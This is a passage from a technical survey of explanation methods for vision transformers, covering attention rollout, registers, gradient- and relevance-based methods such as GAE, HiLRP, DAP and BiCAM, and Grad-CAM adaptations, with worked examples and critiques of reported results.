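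Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. To check whether the new weights were equally good, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model. So the original weights do contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the imitating models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account. They think attention can still supply plausible explanations, but even this is uncertain. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran human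 studies on tasks where attention does agree with feature importance, and concluded that it still failed to increase justified trust and reliance.

The debate applies only partly to ViTs. Jain and Wallace limited their claims to recurrent text models with a single attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that substitute weights are easy to find when about 179 words feed into a single yes-or-no score. They are probably harder to find for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 scores. Token mixing, however, is likely to be worse in a ViT, which mixes tokens in every layer. Mixing is therefore a stronger argument than substitute weights against reading last-layer attention as a map of the image.

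### Values, classes and bright spots in the background

Attention weights also leave out the value vectors. In the two-patch model, the last layer gives p1 a weight of 0.2 and p2 a weight of 0.6. If p1's value vector has length 5 and p2's has length 1, p1 contributes a vector of length 1.0 and p2 one of length 0.6. The map would incorrectly rank p2 above p1, and rollout would not correct this error because it uses the same weights.

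Raw attention and rollout also cannot give separate maps for the elephant and the zebra. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran the perturbation test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the true class. Raw attention scored 48.70 in the negative test and 25.44 in the positive test both times, because the maps were the same.

The attention maps of many ViTs also have a few very bright spots on blank sky or plain walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, to tokens whose vectors are roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2, about 2.4% of tokens were such outliers. They emerged around layer 15 of 40 and after a third of the training, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

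Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to test what the outliers contained. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. They identified the model of an aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from one outlier token and 17.1% from one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

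If the model discards a sky patch's content and uses its token to hold other information, a bright spot on the sky in the attention map correctly shows that the class token takes in a lot from that token. This isn't evidence that the sky mattered, since the token no longer describes it. Rollout can't fully correct this problem, because its identity matrix keeps crediting the sky patch in every layer, including those after the model has discarded the patch's content.

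Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. Models trained with registers had no outliers among their patch tokens and much smoother maps. One register was enough to remove the spots, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the VOC 2007 score of a method that finds objects without supervision from 35.3 to 55.4. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

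Cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful, because the class token can take in content from the registers, which a map of the patches leaves out. Some information that used to appear in the wrong place may now be missing from the map.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on more models. In the second-largest DINOv2, they found dominant spots in the attention map on tokens of normal length, so filtering out long tokens would not clean up every map. They also found outliers in small models and concluded that size alone doesn't explain them. Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in base-size models other than DINOv2, so the new finding corrects their headline claim more than their data. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to imitate registers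 in existing models without retraining, by identifying the neurons whose activations create the long tokens and editing those activations while the model runs.

### TokenTM and the change each token undergoes

Wu and colleagues designed TokenTM to deal with the missing value vectors. They write the output of an attention layer as the original tokens plus a weighted sum of transformed tokens, where the transformation is everything the layer does to a token besides weighting it. For a token $e_j$ that the layer transforms into $\tilde{e}_j$, TokenTM computes

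$$w_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde{e}_j \rVert}{\lVert e_j \rVert}\cdot\frac{\exp(\cos(e_j, \tilde{e}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(e_k, \tilde{e}_k))}$$

The first factor is large if the token got longer, and the second is large if it kept its direction better than other tokens did. TokenTM multiplies each column of the attention matrix by the corresponding $w_j$ and adds the identity matrix. Feed-forward layers get their own matrix, with the weights on the diagonal. The method then multiplies all the matrices, with later layers on the left, starting from the lengths of the input tokens. It also weights each head by the gradient of the class probability, so it doesn't strictly use attention alone and partly resembles the gradient methods in the next section.

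The length factor is clearly justified because longer vectors add more to a sum. The direction factor is harder to defend, because a patch affects the prediction through what it adds to the class token, and a vector that has turned far from its original direction can still add a lot. The direction factors also sum to one over all tokens, so with 197 tokens they average about 0.005. Unless the length ratios are large, the identity matrix therefore dominates each layer far more than it does in rollout.

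Ignoring value vectors is a real gap in the theory, but TokenTM's correction for it changes the measured results only slightly. Although TokenTM beat eight other methods in Wu and colleagues' experiments, most of its improvement over the baseline came from multiplying across layers. In the segmentation test on ViT-B, the baseline had an mIoU of 33.4. Multiplying across layers, without the new weights, raised it to 58.3. Adding the length factor raised it to 59.6, and adding the direction factor raised it to 60.3. The positive perturbation test, where lower is better, shows the same pattern, with 31.95 for the baseline, 16.98 after multiplication and 16.18 for the full method.

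How a method combines the layers seems to matter more. Mehri and colleagues tested several methods from language research that include more of the layer than its attention weights, and found that most did poorly on ViTs when combined by rollout. One of them, ALTI, produced nearly all-zero maps on ViT-B because the product of many small numbers is close to zero. They also found the early layers noisy. Their alternative, SkipPLUS, starts the explanation from each layer in the second half of the network and adds up the resulting maps. Wu and colleagues report that TokenTM improves as it includes more layers, but they added layers starting with the earliest, and the largest gain in mIoU, from 51.1 to 60.3, came with the last three. Both results are consistent with the later layers containing most of the useful signal.

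### DINO: an object outline without a class

In the last layer of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the attention of the class token traces the outlines of objects. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained the model without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. A student network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives another. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

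*Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes a simple way to turn this attention into a mask by multiplying the class token's query by the key of every patch, averaging over the heads and applying a threshold. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap with human-drawn outlines of 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a ViT trained on labels.

Other training methods and designs can also produce such maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares ViTs trained in different ways and finds that three other label-free methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) match DINO's overlap with human outlines. The late layers of models trained on labels or captions do much worse, though their early and middle layers come closer. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports outlines in CRATE, a transformer with a different design, after ordinary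 training on labels. Both papers use the attention head that best matches the human outlines, but choosing that head for a new image requires already having its outline. DINO's maps are also cleaner than those of its successors. Darcet and colleagues call DINO an exception because all the other ViTs they examined had bright spots in the background.

Classified by what it reads from the model, a DINO map belongs among the methods that read attention weights alone. But DINO has no class score, so the map can't explain a classification. It shows where the class token gets its content, which is part of how the model represents the image. Kashefi and colleagues include DINO in their diagram but leave it out of the attention-based branch, and the missing class score is one reason to think they were right to do so.

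Adding a classifier to a frozen model doesn't change its attention maps. Caron and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen DINO model and reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet. One could train another classifier on the same features to detect whether a photograph was taken at sea. Given a picture of a gull over the waves, the first might predict "gull" and the second "at sea". The attention map would be the same for both and would outline the bird, although the second prediction may depend entirely on the water.

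## Methods that add gradients or relevance to attention

The attention map of the gull over the waves was the same for the "gull" classifier and the "at sea" classifier because it doesn't depend on either one's output. A map can differ between the two predictions only if it uses the score of a particular class. One way to use the score is to take its gradient with respect to the attention weights. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the score.

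### Gradients of the class score

The gradient of a class score $y_c$ with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would rise if that weight grew slightly and nothing else changed. For the class token's weight on patch *j* in one head, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{\mathrm{CLS},j}} = w_c \cdot v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the patch's value vector, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to what the head passes to the class token. The gradient with respect to the attention weight therefore depends on the class, through $w_c$, and on the patch's content, through $v_j$, neither of which is included in the attention weight itself. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight gives a rough estimate of the patch's contribution to the score in that layer.

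In the last layer of the two-patch model, the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to p1 and 0.6 to p2. Suppose the gradients for "elephant" are 0, 1 and −1, and all gradients in layer 1 are zero. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0, 0.2 and −0.6. Most methods replace negative products with zero, so p1 scores 0.2 and p2 scores 0, which reverses their ranking by attention. If the gradients for "zebra" are 0, −1 and 1, the same attention weights give p1 a score of 0 and p2 a score of 0.6.

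Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues published in 2021, does little more than average these products. With *L* layers, *H* heads and *N* tokens, Kashefi and colleagues give the score of token *i* as

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[A^{lh}\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{lh})\right]_{ij}$$

*G* holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU is used because many gradients are slightly negative, and together they could outweigh the few large positive ones. However, the printed formula adds up row *i*, which holds what token *i* takes in. In the two-patch model, only the class token's row has non-zero gradients, so both patches would score zero. To measure what a patch passes on, the sum has to run down column *i*, which gives p1 a score of 0.2/6, or about 0.033.

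Transition Attention Maps (TAM), by Yuan and colleagues, also date from 2021. They treat the flow of information through the network as a Markov process, in which each state depends only on the one before it. The states are the token vectors of each layer, and the method steps back through them from the output to the input. It makes the map specific to a class with Integrated Gradients, which needs many gradient computations per map. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) measured 2,204 billion arithmetic operations per map for TAM on ViT-B. The relevance method of Chefer and colleagues needed 378 billion and scored slightly higher in the Pointing Game (0.768 against 0.737).

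LeGrad (Bousselham et al., 2025) computes gradients with respect to the attention maps and aggregates them across layers. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) compares LeGrad with the paper's own method, DAP, using insertion and deletion tests, which measure the model's confidence as the top-ranked regions are added or removed. On ViT-L, the large ViT, LeGrad scored better on both tests, with 0.805 against 0.798 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.343 against 0.398 for deletion (lower is better).

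LeGrad's maps changed less with the class than DAP's. Jo and colleagues calculated a class-sensitivity score from the rank correlation ρ between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. LeGrad scored 0.132 and DAP 0.355. The paper gives the formula as 1 − ρ/2, which would give identical maps a score of 0.5. But rollout, whose two maps are always identical, scored 0.000, so Jo and colleagues probably computed (1 − ρ)/2. If so, the correlation was about 0.74 for LeGrad's two maps and 0.29 for DAP's. Methods that a survey table marks as class-specific can therefore differ widely in how much their maps change with the class.

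### The generic method and what it adds up

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf also published a simpler method that works on transformers with several kinds of attention, including models that combine images and text. Others call it GAE, for Generic Attention-model Explainability. It keeps a table *R* of how much each token owes to each input token. The table starts as the identity matrix, since every token at first contains only itself, and each layer updates it:

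$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

$\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score, the plus sign keeps only positive entries, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. After the last layer, the class token's row of *R* is the map. In the two-patch model, layer 1 leaves *R* unchanged because its gradients are zero. Layer 2 adds 0.2 for p1, so the final row is (1, 0.2, 0).

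Now suppose that layer 1's only non-zero gradient is 1, for p1's attention to p2. That attention weight is 0.1, so after layer 1 the table lists p2's contribution to p1 as 0.1. Layer 2 then adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to p2's relevance for the class token. Content that reaches the class token through another patch is therefore scored only as a product of small numbers.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, examined how much these products matter. For three layers, the updates amount to

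$$(I+\bar{A}_3)(I+\bar{A}_2)(I+\bar{A}_1) = I + (\bar{A}_1+\bar{A}_2+\bar{A}_3) + \text{products of two or three matrices}$$

Cui and Fan computed the weighted attention matrices of ViT-B for 5,000 ImageNet images, a total of 2.3 billion entries. The mean entry was 0.0000212, and only four entries reached 1. Products of such small numbers are close to zero. When Cui and Fan removed tokens in the order given by GAE and in the order given by the plain sum of the layers, the two curves were nearly identical.

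On this model, GAE mostly adds up what each patch passes directly to the class token in each layer. Its formula also traces indirect paths, as rollout does, but they hardly affect the map. If p1's content moved into p2 in an early layer and reached the class token from there, GAE gives p2 nearly all the credit. Rollout was supposed to solve this same mixing problem.

Cui and Fan also object to the products in principle. In a linear model without constant terms, the entries of attention times gradient in one layer add up to the output, so each entry is a contribution in the output's units. If the model predicted a length in metres, each entry would be a length, a product of two entries would be an area and a product of three would be a volume, and GAE would add them all together.

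Multiplying every class score by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it multiplies each single matrix by ten and each product of two matrices by a hundred. The ranking of the patches could therefore change even though the model's decisions don't. When Cui and Fan made the inputs to a toy model 10,000 times larger, the products grew from about 2% of the sum of the single matrices to thousands of times that sum. This scaling problem does little harm in ViT-B, where the entries they measured were small. In DETR, an object detector, 1,025 of 26.5 billion entries reached 1, but the count alone doesn't show whether any map got worse.

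Their replacement, Cumulative Asset Holdings, compares the patches to a clan whose members jointly own the class score. Every layer is a meeting at which they redistribute it, and in the end the class token owns everything. The method uses Integrated Gradients to estimate each patch's holdings before every layer and adds them up:

$$\mathrm{CAH}_i = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \mathrm{IG}_i^{(l)}$$

The sum counts relevance again in every layer where it stays at the same patch. A patch that holds 2 points of relevance through 12 layers scores 24, while a patch that passes its 2 points to the class token in the first layer scores only 2. The result therefore depends as much on how long relevance stayed at a patch as on how much came from it. Because Cui and Fan consider the usual tests flawed, they judge the method only by the numerical error of Integrated Gradients. There is therefore no measured evidence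 that the method's maps are more faithful than GAE's.

### Relevance and conservation

LRP starts with the class score $f_c(x)$ at the output and calls it relevance. Each layer receives relevance from the layer above and distributes it over its own inputs. The total must stay the same throughout, a requirement known as conservation. With $r_k^{(\ell)}$ for the relevance of the *k*-th value that enters layer ℓ of a network with *L* layers, it reads

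$$f_c(x) = \sum_k r_k^{(L)} = \sum_k r_k^{(L-1)} = \cdots = \sum_k r_k^{(1)}$$

If conservation holds down to the pixels, a pixel with a relevance of 0.5 accounts for 0.5 points of the class score. The values in a GAE map can only be used to rank the patches.

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If an output has inputs 3 and 2 with weights 2 and −1, the contributions are 6 and −2 and the output is 4, so the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. The z⁺ rule, a variant, counts only positive weights and gives the inputs 4 and 0. The γ rule, a compromise between the two, enlarges positive weights by a chosen factor. With γ = 0.25, it gives 5.45 and −1.45.

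All three rules conserve the total of 4, but they differ on whether the second input counts against the output. Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so a map that put the whole score on one corner pixel would also satisfy it. The LRP variant made for CNNs came from a family of methods designed to conserve relevance, yet it ranked the patches of a ViT hardly better than chance. Conservation gives the scores a unit, but the rules must also follow what the network computed.

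Partial LRP, which Voita and colleagues introduced for language transformers in 2019, uses LRP to find out which attention heads matter. It propagates relevance back only as far as the heads, not to the input. Kashefi and colleagues list it as not class-specific, even though the relevance starts from an output score.

### Three ingredients in one formula

The relevance method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* uses attention matrices, gradients and LRP together, which is why surveys disagree about where to put it. For each block *b*, it computes

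$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(n_b)})^+\right]$$

and then multiplies the matrices of all blocks, as rollout does. $R^{(n_b)}$ is the relevance that LRP assigns to each entry of the attention matrix. GAE has the same form, but with the attention weight in place of the relevance.

The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to assign relevance values to the entries of each attention matrix, and it uses these matrices to connect the layers. The values also reflect the value vectors and feed-forward layers because LRP passes relevance through them. Most of the explanation's dependence on the class comes from the gradient, as LRP alone was largely insensitive to the class.

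The label "attention-based" correctly describes where the method hooks into the model, but it can mislead readers about which evidence applies. Attention weights never appear as scores in the map, so evidence that large weights can have small effects doesn't count directly against the method. Objections to multiplying matrices across layers do apply directly. Cui and Fan measured only GAE, but their expansion applies equally to this formula.

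Classifying the method as LRP would also be misleading, because its final map does not conserve relevance. Multiplying by gradients, removing negative entries and chaining the matrices all change the total relevance. The method is most accurately classified by listing its properties: it uses the attention matrices of all layers, scores them with relevance and gradients, and leaves the model unchanged.

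Recent comparisons with rollout are mixed, and adding gradients or relevance to attention evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement on larger models. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) subtracted the area under the curve in the positive perturbation test from the area in the negative one, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet, the relevance method scored 0.340 and rollout 0.269. Jo and colleagues also found the relevance method better on ViT-B, where it scored 0.703 for insertion and rollout scored 0.654. On ViT-L, rollout scored higher for insertion, with 0.694 against 0.632, and also did better on the deletion test.

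### Rules for the inside of a transformer layer

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds rules to LRP for three transformer operations that LRP handles poorly. For the softmax, it uses a Taylor expansion to replace the function with a linear approximation. Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, such as attention weights and values, each receives half of the relevance. Normalisation steps pass relevance through unchanged.

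Normalisation needs its own rule because multiplying each input by its gradient, a common way of computing relevance, gives relevances that don't add up to the output. For example, the function $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ with inputs 3 and 1 has an output of 0.75 and gradients of 1/16 and −3/16. The products are 3/16 and −3/16, which add up to zero. The same happens with any function whose output stays the same when all inputs are scaled by the same factor. If the method treats the divisor, 4, as a constant, the first input receives 3/4 and the second receives 0, so the relevances add up to the output.

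In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues supply the rules that AttnLRP lacks for hierarchical transformers. To avoid writing new ones for each architecture, they break its operations down into four types:

| Operation type | Examples | What happens to relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | query, key and value projections; patch merging | divides in proportion to contributions, using the γ rule |
| Bilinear mixing | queries times keys; attention weights times values | flows through one factor, with the other held constant |
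| Normalisation and gating | softmax, LayerNorm | passes through, with the divisor or gate held constant |
| Reindexing | splitting heads, shifting windows | moves with the values |

If each operation conserves relevance, any sequence of them does too. To cover a new model, a researcher only has to assign each module to a type. For example, Swin's patch merging concatenates the vectors of four neighbouring tokens and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Concatenation is reindexing and the multiplication is a linear map, so neither needs a special rule. PVT's reduction of keys and values has the same form.

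HiLRP holds the attention weights constant when it propagates relevance through their product with the values, so all the relevance goes to the values. In an ablation, this rule preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's Taylor rule. The Taylor rule located objects better on ViT-B, but Nishankar and colleagues accept weaker localization in exchange for better conservation. A map that holds the attention weights constant shows which content reached the output, but it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that made the model attend there. For example, if a collar causes the model to attend to a dog's face, the face can receive all the relevance.

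HiLRP can also explain outputs other than class scores. Nishankar and colleagues used it to explain the similarity between a model's representations of a photograph and its mirror image, an output available even from models trained without labels, such as DINO. With CLIP, they explained how well an image matched a caption, and the map changed with the caption.

### What HiLRP conserves in practice

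Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with an extended AttnLRP that uses ordinary gradients wherever it lacks a rule. They ran both on 100 images and divided the sum of each pixel map by the class score, so perfect conservation would give 1.

| Model | Extended AttnLRP, Pointing Game | Extended AttnLRP, sum / score | HiLRP, Pointing Game | HiLRP, sum / score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
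| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On four of the five models, the extended AttnLRP conserved none of the total relevance, but its maps still pointed to the object in at least 80% of images. A localisation test can't detect this failure because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point. This is the best argument for checking conservation separately.

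The same figures weaken the claim that HiLRP decomposes the prediction. Its pixel map accounts for only 13% of the class score on EfficientViT-B1 and 77% on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge the gap and limit the exact guarantee to tokens, where they checked it in a high-precision reference implementation. They attribute the deviation to the γ rule in the patch embedding and convolutional layers. HiLRP avoids totals of zero, but a pixel's score on these models is not its exact share of the prediction.

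An independent check compared HiLRP and Grad-CAM with estimated Shapley values for image segments. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's score when added to different combinations of the other segments. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.528 on Swin, 0.531 on PVT and 0.417 on EfficientViT, compared with 0.515, 0.449 and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. With 50 images, only the difference on EfficientViT was clearly larger than the uncertainty. The result supports HiLRP over Grad-CAM on EfficientViT but gives little reason to prefer it on Swin.

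HiLRP's lowest Pointing Game score was 0.70, on the plain ViT-B, where AttnLRP scored 0.78. It scored 0.86 on MobileViT, and its scores covered a wider range across architectures than those of LIME, a perturbation method. Nishankar and colleagues' results therefore contradict their statements that HiLRP scored lowest on MobileViT and varied least across architectures. HiLRP had the highest average score over the eight transformers.

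MobileViT is outside the four types because one of its normalisation steps subtracts an average over the whole image, which makes every location depend on every other. State-space models, which pass information along a sequence without attention, would need a fifth rule. The choice of γ also matters more than the theory suggests. It changes how the map looks on every model, and on EfficientViT-B2 the total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero. The test images were also easy, because a fixed bright spot in the centre, made without using the image, scored better than every method on two of the localisation measures.

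### Steering the propagation with gradients

DAP, or decision-aware attention propagation, starts from rollout and makes it class-specific. Jo and colleagues first compute a Grad-CAM score for every patch and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The class token gets a fixed 1. With $\tilde{A} = A + I$ and $d$ for these scores, each layer's entries become

$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \tilde{A}_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j$$

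DAP then rescales each row to sum to one and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. Jo and colleagues note that the rescaling cancels $d_i$, because it is the same throughout row *i*. Only $d_j$, the score of the token that passes content on, affects the result. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score gets a zero, so it can't pass on anything in any layer.

The ablation of DAP shows that most of the class information comes from Grad-CAM. On ViT-B, ordinary rollout had a class sensitivity of 0.000. Multiplying the finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM scores raised this to 0.252, and using the scores in every layer raised it to 0.259. Grad-CAM alone reached 0.262. DAP produced more compact maps, which is not evidence that they are more faithful. On ViT-T, the smallest model, DAP did worse than rollout in both the insertion and deletion tests.

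Gradient-skipping propagation, or GradSkip, addresses rollout's assumption that old and new content always contribute half each. Buratti and colleagues estimate the split from the gradients and token vectors of each layer. Relevance then moves down by one layer according to

$$R^{l-1} = \beta_{\mathrm{main}}\,(\tilde{W}^{l})^{\top} R^{l} + \beta_{\mathrm{skip}}\,R^{l}$$

where $\tilde{W}$ is a weighted attention matrix and the two β values add up to one. The method also gives more weight to heads with large gradients and concentrated attention.

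A block that barely changes its input is meant to send nearly all relevance along the skip path. The printed formula for β doesn't achieve this if the block's output includes the residual connection. The formula compares the gradient-weighted sizes of the output and the input. For a block that changes nothing, these sizes are equal and β is 0.5, the same fixed share as in rollout.

GradSkip also uses only the patch tokens, not the class token. In a standard ViT, the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero, so an implementation must take its starting values from an earlier point. Buratti and colleagues concede that leaving out the class token may lose useful information. They also rescale the relevance after every layer to keep its total constant. This is not conservation in the LRP sense, because the total starts at one instead of the class score, and rescaling would give any map a constant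 total.

On ViT-B, GradSkip scored 0.45 for insertion minus deletion (higher is better) when grey replaced the removed pixels. The relevance method of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.29, and MUTEX, a perturbation method that needed 14 times as much computation, scored 0.43. The lead over MUTEX depends on tuning, since GradSkip fell to 0.37 without its threshold for weak heads. Buratti and colleagues drew both the tuning images and the test images from the ImageNet validation set.

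Their Pointing Game score for AttnLRP on ViT-B, 0.484, is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 that Nishankar and colleagues report in *HiLRP*. The tests used different numbers of images and possibly different trained models and implementations. The difference is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new methods.

### What discarding negative evidence costs

In the two-patch example, the product for p2 was −0.6. The methods above treat such a number in different ways:

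| Treatment | p1 | p2 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gradient | 0.2 | 0.6 | raw attention |
| Keep only positive products | 0.2 | 0 | Grad-SAM, GAE |
| Take absolute values | 0.2 | 0.6 | GradSkip, in a more complex formula |
| Keep the sign | 0.2 | −0.6 | BiCAM |

Keeping only positive products hides p2, the largest influence in the layer, so a viewer of the map can't tell whether p2 had no effect or counted against the class. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, for example, the map wouldn't show whether the zebra played no part or nearly changed the prediction. Taking absolute values keeps p2 visible but makes it look like the main reason for the prediction.

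Clipping can also give a positive score to a patch that has no net effect. Suppose one head gives a patch +0.3 and another gives it −0.3. The two values cancel, but GAE sets the negative one to zero before averaging, so the patch receives 0.15. This may be one reason GAE gives positive scores to background and competing objects.

BiCAM, the method that Su and Luo propose, removes the clipping. For each of the last eight layers of a 12-layer ViT, it computes

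$$\mathrm{mask}^{(l)} = \sum_{h}\left(V_h^{(l)}\cdot w_c^{(l)}\right)\odot \alpha_h^{(l)}$$

and adds up the results. $V_h$ holds the values of head *h*, and $\alpha_h$ is the class token's attention, which BiCAM first makes more even. By the chain rule given earlier, the term in brackets is the gradient with respect to the attention weights. BiCAM is therefore close to the plain sum that GAE amounts to on ViT-B, except that it keeps the sign and leaves out the early layers.

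On ImageNet, BiCAM had a perturbation score of 0.382, well above rollout's 0.269 but only narrowly above the 0.369 of AGCAM, an adaptation of Grad-CAM to attention that discards negative values. AGCAM did slightly better when Su and Luo removed the most important patches first. BiCAM's advantage over it came entirely from removing the least important patches first, where one would expect negative evidence to help. A signed map ranks patches that count against the class lowest, so removing them first keeps the score high, whereas a clipped map gives them the same zero as irrelevant patches.

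Still, this doesn't prove that the sign caused the improvement. BiCAM also differs from its rivals in its choice of layers and its softened attention, and Su and Luo did not test a clipped version of it. On VOC 2012, another photo collection, softening the attention more raised the perturbation score from 0.463 to 0.490, a gain about three quarters the size of BiCAM's lead over AGCAM there. Su and Luo kept the weaker softening because it outlined objects better.

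The negative half of the map was less accurate than the positive half. On VOC 2012, the negative half's overlap with competing objects was 0.259, while the positive half's overlap with the target was 0.370. On the more crowded COCO scenes, the figures were 0.114 and 0.297. A blue (negative) region is therefore only a rough guide to which object the model treated as evidence against the class.

Signed maps can also be used to calculate the ratio of total support to total opposition. Su and Luo found that this ratio rose when they altered images imperceptibly to fool the model, and they propose using it to detect such attacks. But their detection score is the difference between the altered image's ratio and the original's. Someone who receives a suspicious image usually doesn't have the original, so the reported detection rates may not hold in practice.

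The zero point that separates support from opposition depends partly on how the model stores its constants, which makes it harder to read a negative score as evidence against the class. Attention weights in a row always add up to one, so adding the same vector to every value vector in a head shifts the head's output by a constant. If a later constant term is adjusted to cancel this shift, the model computes exactly the same outputs, but the gradients with respect to the attention weights all change by the same amount. If they rise by 2 in the two-patch example, they become 2, 3 and 1, and both patches score +0.6. The problem affects both BiCAM and the clipped methods, since GAE and Grad-SAM discard values below the same zero point.

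## General attribution methods applied to transformers

Many attribution methods are older than the ViT or were not designed for a particular architecture. They don't need an attention matrix. Some take gradients at a chosen layer, and others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Kashefi and colleagues write that researchers have applied Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to ViTs "directly", but applying Grad-CAM to a ViT involves many decisions.

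### Grad-CAM and the feature maps it expects

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. If $A^k$ is the map of channel *k*, with height *H* and width *W*, the method first averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all positions of that map. The result is one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

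It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to trunks, and their weights for "zebra" are 2 and −1. A position with values of 3 and 0 scores 6. A position with values of 1 and 4 scores −2, which becomes 0.

Wall and colleagues name two assumptions behind this. The features must have a spatial layout, and each channel must encode a visual pattern that is meaningful by itself. The second assumption is stricter than the formula requires. At each position, the sum over channels is the dot product of the averaged gradient and the feature vector, which stays the same if both vectors are rewritten in new axes where no single channel has a clear meaning. The formula does require one set of weights that suits every position. This is reasonable in a CNN, because the same filters slide over the whole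 image. A ViT also applies the same matrices to every token, but some of its patch tokens may hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch.

### The choices a ViT forces

Applying Grad-CAM to a ViT first requires choosing what counts as the feature map. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in each layer. The classifier uses only the final class token, which explains the last column of the table.

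| Tensor | Contents | Gradient at the patches in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | normalised tokens entering attention | non-zero |
| F2 | attention matrix of each head | non-zero only in the class token's row |
| F3 | output of each head (attention times values) | zero |
| F4 | normalised tokens entering the feed-forward layer | zero |
| F5 | output of the feed-forward layer | zero |
| F6 | tokens leaving the layer | zero |

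The next decision is whether to average the gradient over the patch tokens or take it at the class token. Averaging follows the original formula, which averages over positions, but in the last layer it gives a blank map for F3 to F6. Taking the gradient at the class token and applying it to the patch features avoids the blank map, but assumes that a direction that raises the class score in the class token means the same thing in a patch token.

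F2 and F3 also come in 12 heads. Opposite scores from different heads cancel only if one adds the heads before applying the ReLU. With attention matrices, the result also depends on how one uses the gradient. In the two-patch model, p1 and p2 had gradients of 1 and −1 for "elephant". Treating the head as a channel averages these gradients, giving a weight of 0 and an empty map. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient highlights p1. Wall and colleagues found several papers that multiply entry by entry in this way but still call the result Grad-CAM. Grad-SAM uses a similar operation, and Kashefi and colleagues classify it as an attention-based method.

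Finally, the patch scores have to be put back on the 14 by 14 grid. The usual procedure then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the highest-scoring patch gets a 1 however weak the signal was. One of the formulas that Wall and colleagues print for F3 can't produce a grid, because it keeps only the class token's row, which holds 64 features and no patches. Their verbal description works because it keeps the patch rows.

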